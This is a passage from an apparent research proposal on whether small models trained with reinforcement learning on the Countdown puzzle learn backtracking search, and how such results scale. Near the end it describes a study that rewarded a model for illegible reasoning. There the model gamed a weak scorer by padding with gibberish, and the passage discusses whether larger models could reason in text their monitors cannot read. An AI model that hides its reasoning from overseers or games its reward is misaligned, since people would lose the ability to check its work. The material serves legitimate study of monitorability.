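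These models would have been trained on far less text than Qwen2.5 or Olmo 3, and might be too weak at arithmetic to earn any reward. The experimenters should check this with a short pilot before the full sweep. If the models fail, the experimenters could instead continue training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 10 billion tokens of each mixture, for about $580 per version. This would give them a stronger model, but they could no longer compare model sizes.

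### Controls and measurements

Measuring the base models first, as Qu proposes, is essential. Before training with any reward, each of the nine models should attempt the test puzzles thousands of times under several prompts, so that a later gain cannot be mistaken for recovery from an unsuitable prompt template.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Reward for format alone | The model writes more attempts because training favours longer or tidier answers |
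| Random reward | Training strengthens existing habits without any information about correctness |
| Failed attempts replaced by filler or by attempts at another puzzle | The model needs more tokens, not the content of its attempts |
| Training to answer immediately | The model can solve the puzzles without writing a search |
| Puzzles whose solutions have a pattern absent from training | The model has memorized patterns |
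| Random guessing with the same number of attempts | The model succeeds by trying many expressions in no useful order |

The first two controls need extra training. Running both from all nine base models, with three seeds, one puzzle size and one budget, would add 54 runs, or $1,620 at TinyZero's price. The researchers can apply the filler test to models they have already trained.

A program that checks the attempts in each trace should count rearrangements of an expression as the same expression. Otherwise, the trace that reached 24 on its twentieth attempt would appear to contain more exploration than it does. To meet the definition of search used here, a model should also choose its next attempt based on whether the last result was too high or too low.

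The researchers should also decide in advance which saved version of each model to test. Jayadas and colleagues chose the best of roughly 18 to 31 versions on the same questions they used for the reported result. They acknowledge that this inflates the scores, perhaps by different amounts for different rewards. Choosing the version on a separate set of puzzles would avoid this.

### Predicting larger runs from smaller ones

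Some evidence suggests that the results of reinforcement learning follow regular trends. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a power law for mathematical reasoning, in which test loss falls in a straight line as training resources rise when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. The steepness of the line, k, measures how efficiently a model learns. With a k of 0.1, for example, ten times the resources would multiply the loss by 10⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.79.

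The study used this relationship to predict how efficiently a larger model would learn, and to estimate how a run would end from its early stages. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the gains in k shrank as size increased. The pattern also held for Llama 3 models. These results are good evidence that smaller runs can predict mathematical performance, but a smooth fall in loss could hide a change in how a model solves problems.

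Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that a model's average prediction error can fall smoothly while its accuracy on particular tasks rises, levels off or drops. They trained a network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from the earlier results of open models. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. The open models had not necessarily gone through reinforcement learning, but a count of backtracks, like accuracy on a particular task, is a narrow measure and may be just as irregular.

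A sweep could mistake unstable training for an effect of model size. On Countdown with the ordinary checker, Cai and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.7 per cent accuracy, but their 3-billion-parameter model reached only 53.5. On a set of general mathematics problems, accuracy rose with size, from 50.9 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.8 at 3 billion and 66.2 at 7 billion. The Countdown gap is less than twice its standard error, which reflects only the choice of test puzzles, not differences between training runs. Still, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown improved at first and then declined during training. Cai and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch between the probabilities calculated while generating answers and those calculated while updating the model.

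Average scores in games can change unevenly as training grows, which makes them hard to predict. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers agents that play the game Craftax, describes how earlier researchers instead measured an agent's performance by the least computation needed to match it. A similar measure may help in the sweep, such as how many sampled answers a model needs to reach 40 per cent on four-number puzzles. This would avoid comparing gains near the top of the scale, where a strong model has little room to improve.

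The researchers should publish their prediction after finishing the two smaller sizes and before training the largest. Let D be the gap in accuracy on four-number puzzles between models that read 1 per cent written-out searches and models that read none. If D changes in a straight line with the logarithm of size, then

D(3B) = D(1.5B) + 0.63 × [D(1.5B) − D(0.5B)]

The factor of 0.63 is ln 2 / ln 3, because model size doubles in the last step and triples in the step before. If D were 10 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 16 at 1.5 billion, the prediction for 3 billion would be about 20.

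A line always fits two points, so the two smaller sizes cannot show whether the relationship is straight. Adding a fourth size of 150 million parameters would test this, and pretraining it on all three mixtures would cost less than $400. The researchers should also commit to a direction, and a reasonable prediction is that D stays above zero at 3 billion parameters for at least four of the five seeds. If D fell to zero, larger models would seem to pick up backtracking without the added text. Backtracking is rare in Llama-3.1-70B, which suggests that size alone does not produce it.

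### Where small models can mislead

Jayadas and colleagues report a case where a standard method performed poorly on a small model. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions with a tool that retrieves passages from Wikipedia. (They call this search, meaning looking things up rather than trying and rejecting candidates.) They compared three rewards. Exact match, the usual one, gives 1 for the reference answer and 0 for anything else. The second gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the third does the same but never gives less than 0.1 for a well-formed answer.

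The untrained model gave an exact answer to 9.2 per cent of the test questions. After at most 180 training steps, the average was 27.1 per cent with the exact-match reward and 30.5 and 30.7 per cent with the other two. The exact-match reward gave the lowest score with all three seeds, although the test counted exact matches.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact-match scoring produced too many groups in which every answer earned zero. Early in one set of runs, about 4.7 per cent of answers were exactly right. If all questions were equally hard, 79 per cent of groups of five would contain no correct answer, compared with 46 per cent of groups of 16. Larger groups might therefore have solved the problem as well as partial credit did, a possibility that Jayadas and colleagues list as untested.

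On questions that needed several facts, models trained with exact match failed to complete 22.8 per cent of their attempts, compared with 12.7 and 5.0 per cent for models trained with the other rewards. But when they finished after two lookups, they were slightly more accurate than the others. A low score in the Countdown sweep could likewise come from a model that searches reasonably well but does not stop when it should.

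The ranking of the rewards may change with longer training or larger models. In a run with one seed, the score with the exact-match reward rose from 24.9 to 31.8 per cent when training continued to 310 steps, overtaking one of the other rewards. Other experiments conflict on partial credit, which did better in a 7-billion-parameter model but worse in a study of models with 3 billion parameters or more. This evidence does not show that the best reward changes with model size, but it does show that a failure at 0.8 billion parameters could come from a lack of early successes, a problem that a larger model might not have. The sweep should therefore include a comparison in which the puzzles are chosen for each model size so that all sizes start with the same success rate.

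*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a second small study, has the opposite difficulty because its failure looks reassuring. It describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve mathematics problems with reasoning that people could not read. The reward combined correct answers with an illegibility score from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. If reward could produce such reasoning, a model might search in text that looks like nonsense.

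With a weak version of the scoring, the model cheated by writing a long stretch of gibberish and then solving the problem in ordinary language. With a stricter version, it never found reasoning that was both illegible and useful, even after about 4,000 steps and 4 million answers. It either wrote useless text or kept reasoning legibly.

The author urges caution partly because the model was small and the search for good training settings was incomplete. One commenter expected the model to be 10 to 1,000 times too small to develop illegible reasoning, which would put the necessary size between 15 billion and 1.5 trillion parameters. The study didn't test that estimate. But a useful code is hard to invent by chance, and a larger model may start with a better command of abbreviations, other languages or unusual notation. If it occasionally produced a useful illegible trace, training could reinforce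 it.

Other results already differ between model sizes. Zhao and colleagues' larger model converged on a different answer format from the smaller one, and the attention heads that check Countdown answers in a 3-billion-parameter model have no equally simple counterpart in a 14-billion-parameter one. The minimum share of search text in the sweep may also depend on model size. A result that follows from the training algorithm, such as GRPO's need for rewards that differ within a group, is more likely to carry over to frontier models.

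### What frontier training adds

Frontier models are larger than those in the sweep and also get more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, now an old example, sampled about 5.3 million answers, roughly 20 times as many as the Countdown runs of Gandhi and colleagues, and its limit on answer length was at least 32 times as high. With so many samples, training can bring out and strengthen behaviour that a small run would probably never produce. The sweep could extend a few runs to ten times their normal length to see whether the differences between pretraining mixtures shrink.

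Frontier models also learn from many kinds of task. In *RLVE*, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, in about 1,100 GPU-hours. The model had already stopped improving on its original data, and another 3,600 GPU-hours on that data added 0.49 points. A sweep limited to Countdown may therefore underestimate how general a learned method can become. It may also overestimate how much a model needs examples of backtracking, since other tasks could teach it to backtrack.

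A model that can run code may learn from an error message that it has failed, instead of detecting the failure itself. This setting is closer to the proofs about trees and graphs than to Countdown. A frontier model with such tools could therefore search competently without a strong internal check. To study this, experimenters could give some Countdown models a calculator and see whether they still develop the attention heads that recognize a correct answer.

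Long tasks make backtracking harder too. In Countdown, a model can abandon an expression by starting a new line, and the original numbers are still available. A model that has edited files may first have to undo its changes, and some actions cannot be undone. A single reward at the end also covers many more decisions, which makes it harder to tell useful steps from useless ones. Adding numbers to a puzzle increases its depth but does not reproduce either difficulty.

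The ability to read a small model's search may not carry over to larger models either. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. The failure to produce useful illegible reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence that larger models will keep their search in readable text. So the sweep should test how much the answer depends on the trace at every model size, rather than assume that a result from the smallest models still holds.

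Researchers could use Olmo 3 to test whether the results hold at a scale between the sweep and frontier models. They would continue pretraining both Olmo models on 10 billion tokens from each of the two mixtures that differed most in the sweep, then train them with reinforcement learning on Countdown. The 32-billion-parameter model is more than ten times as large as any model in the sweep, and the extra pretraining would cost about $2,700 per mixture at the same assumed prices. If the predicted gap disappeared in the Olmo models, researchers would have little reason to expect it in a frontier model.
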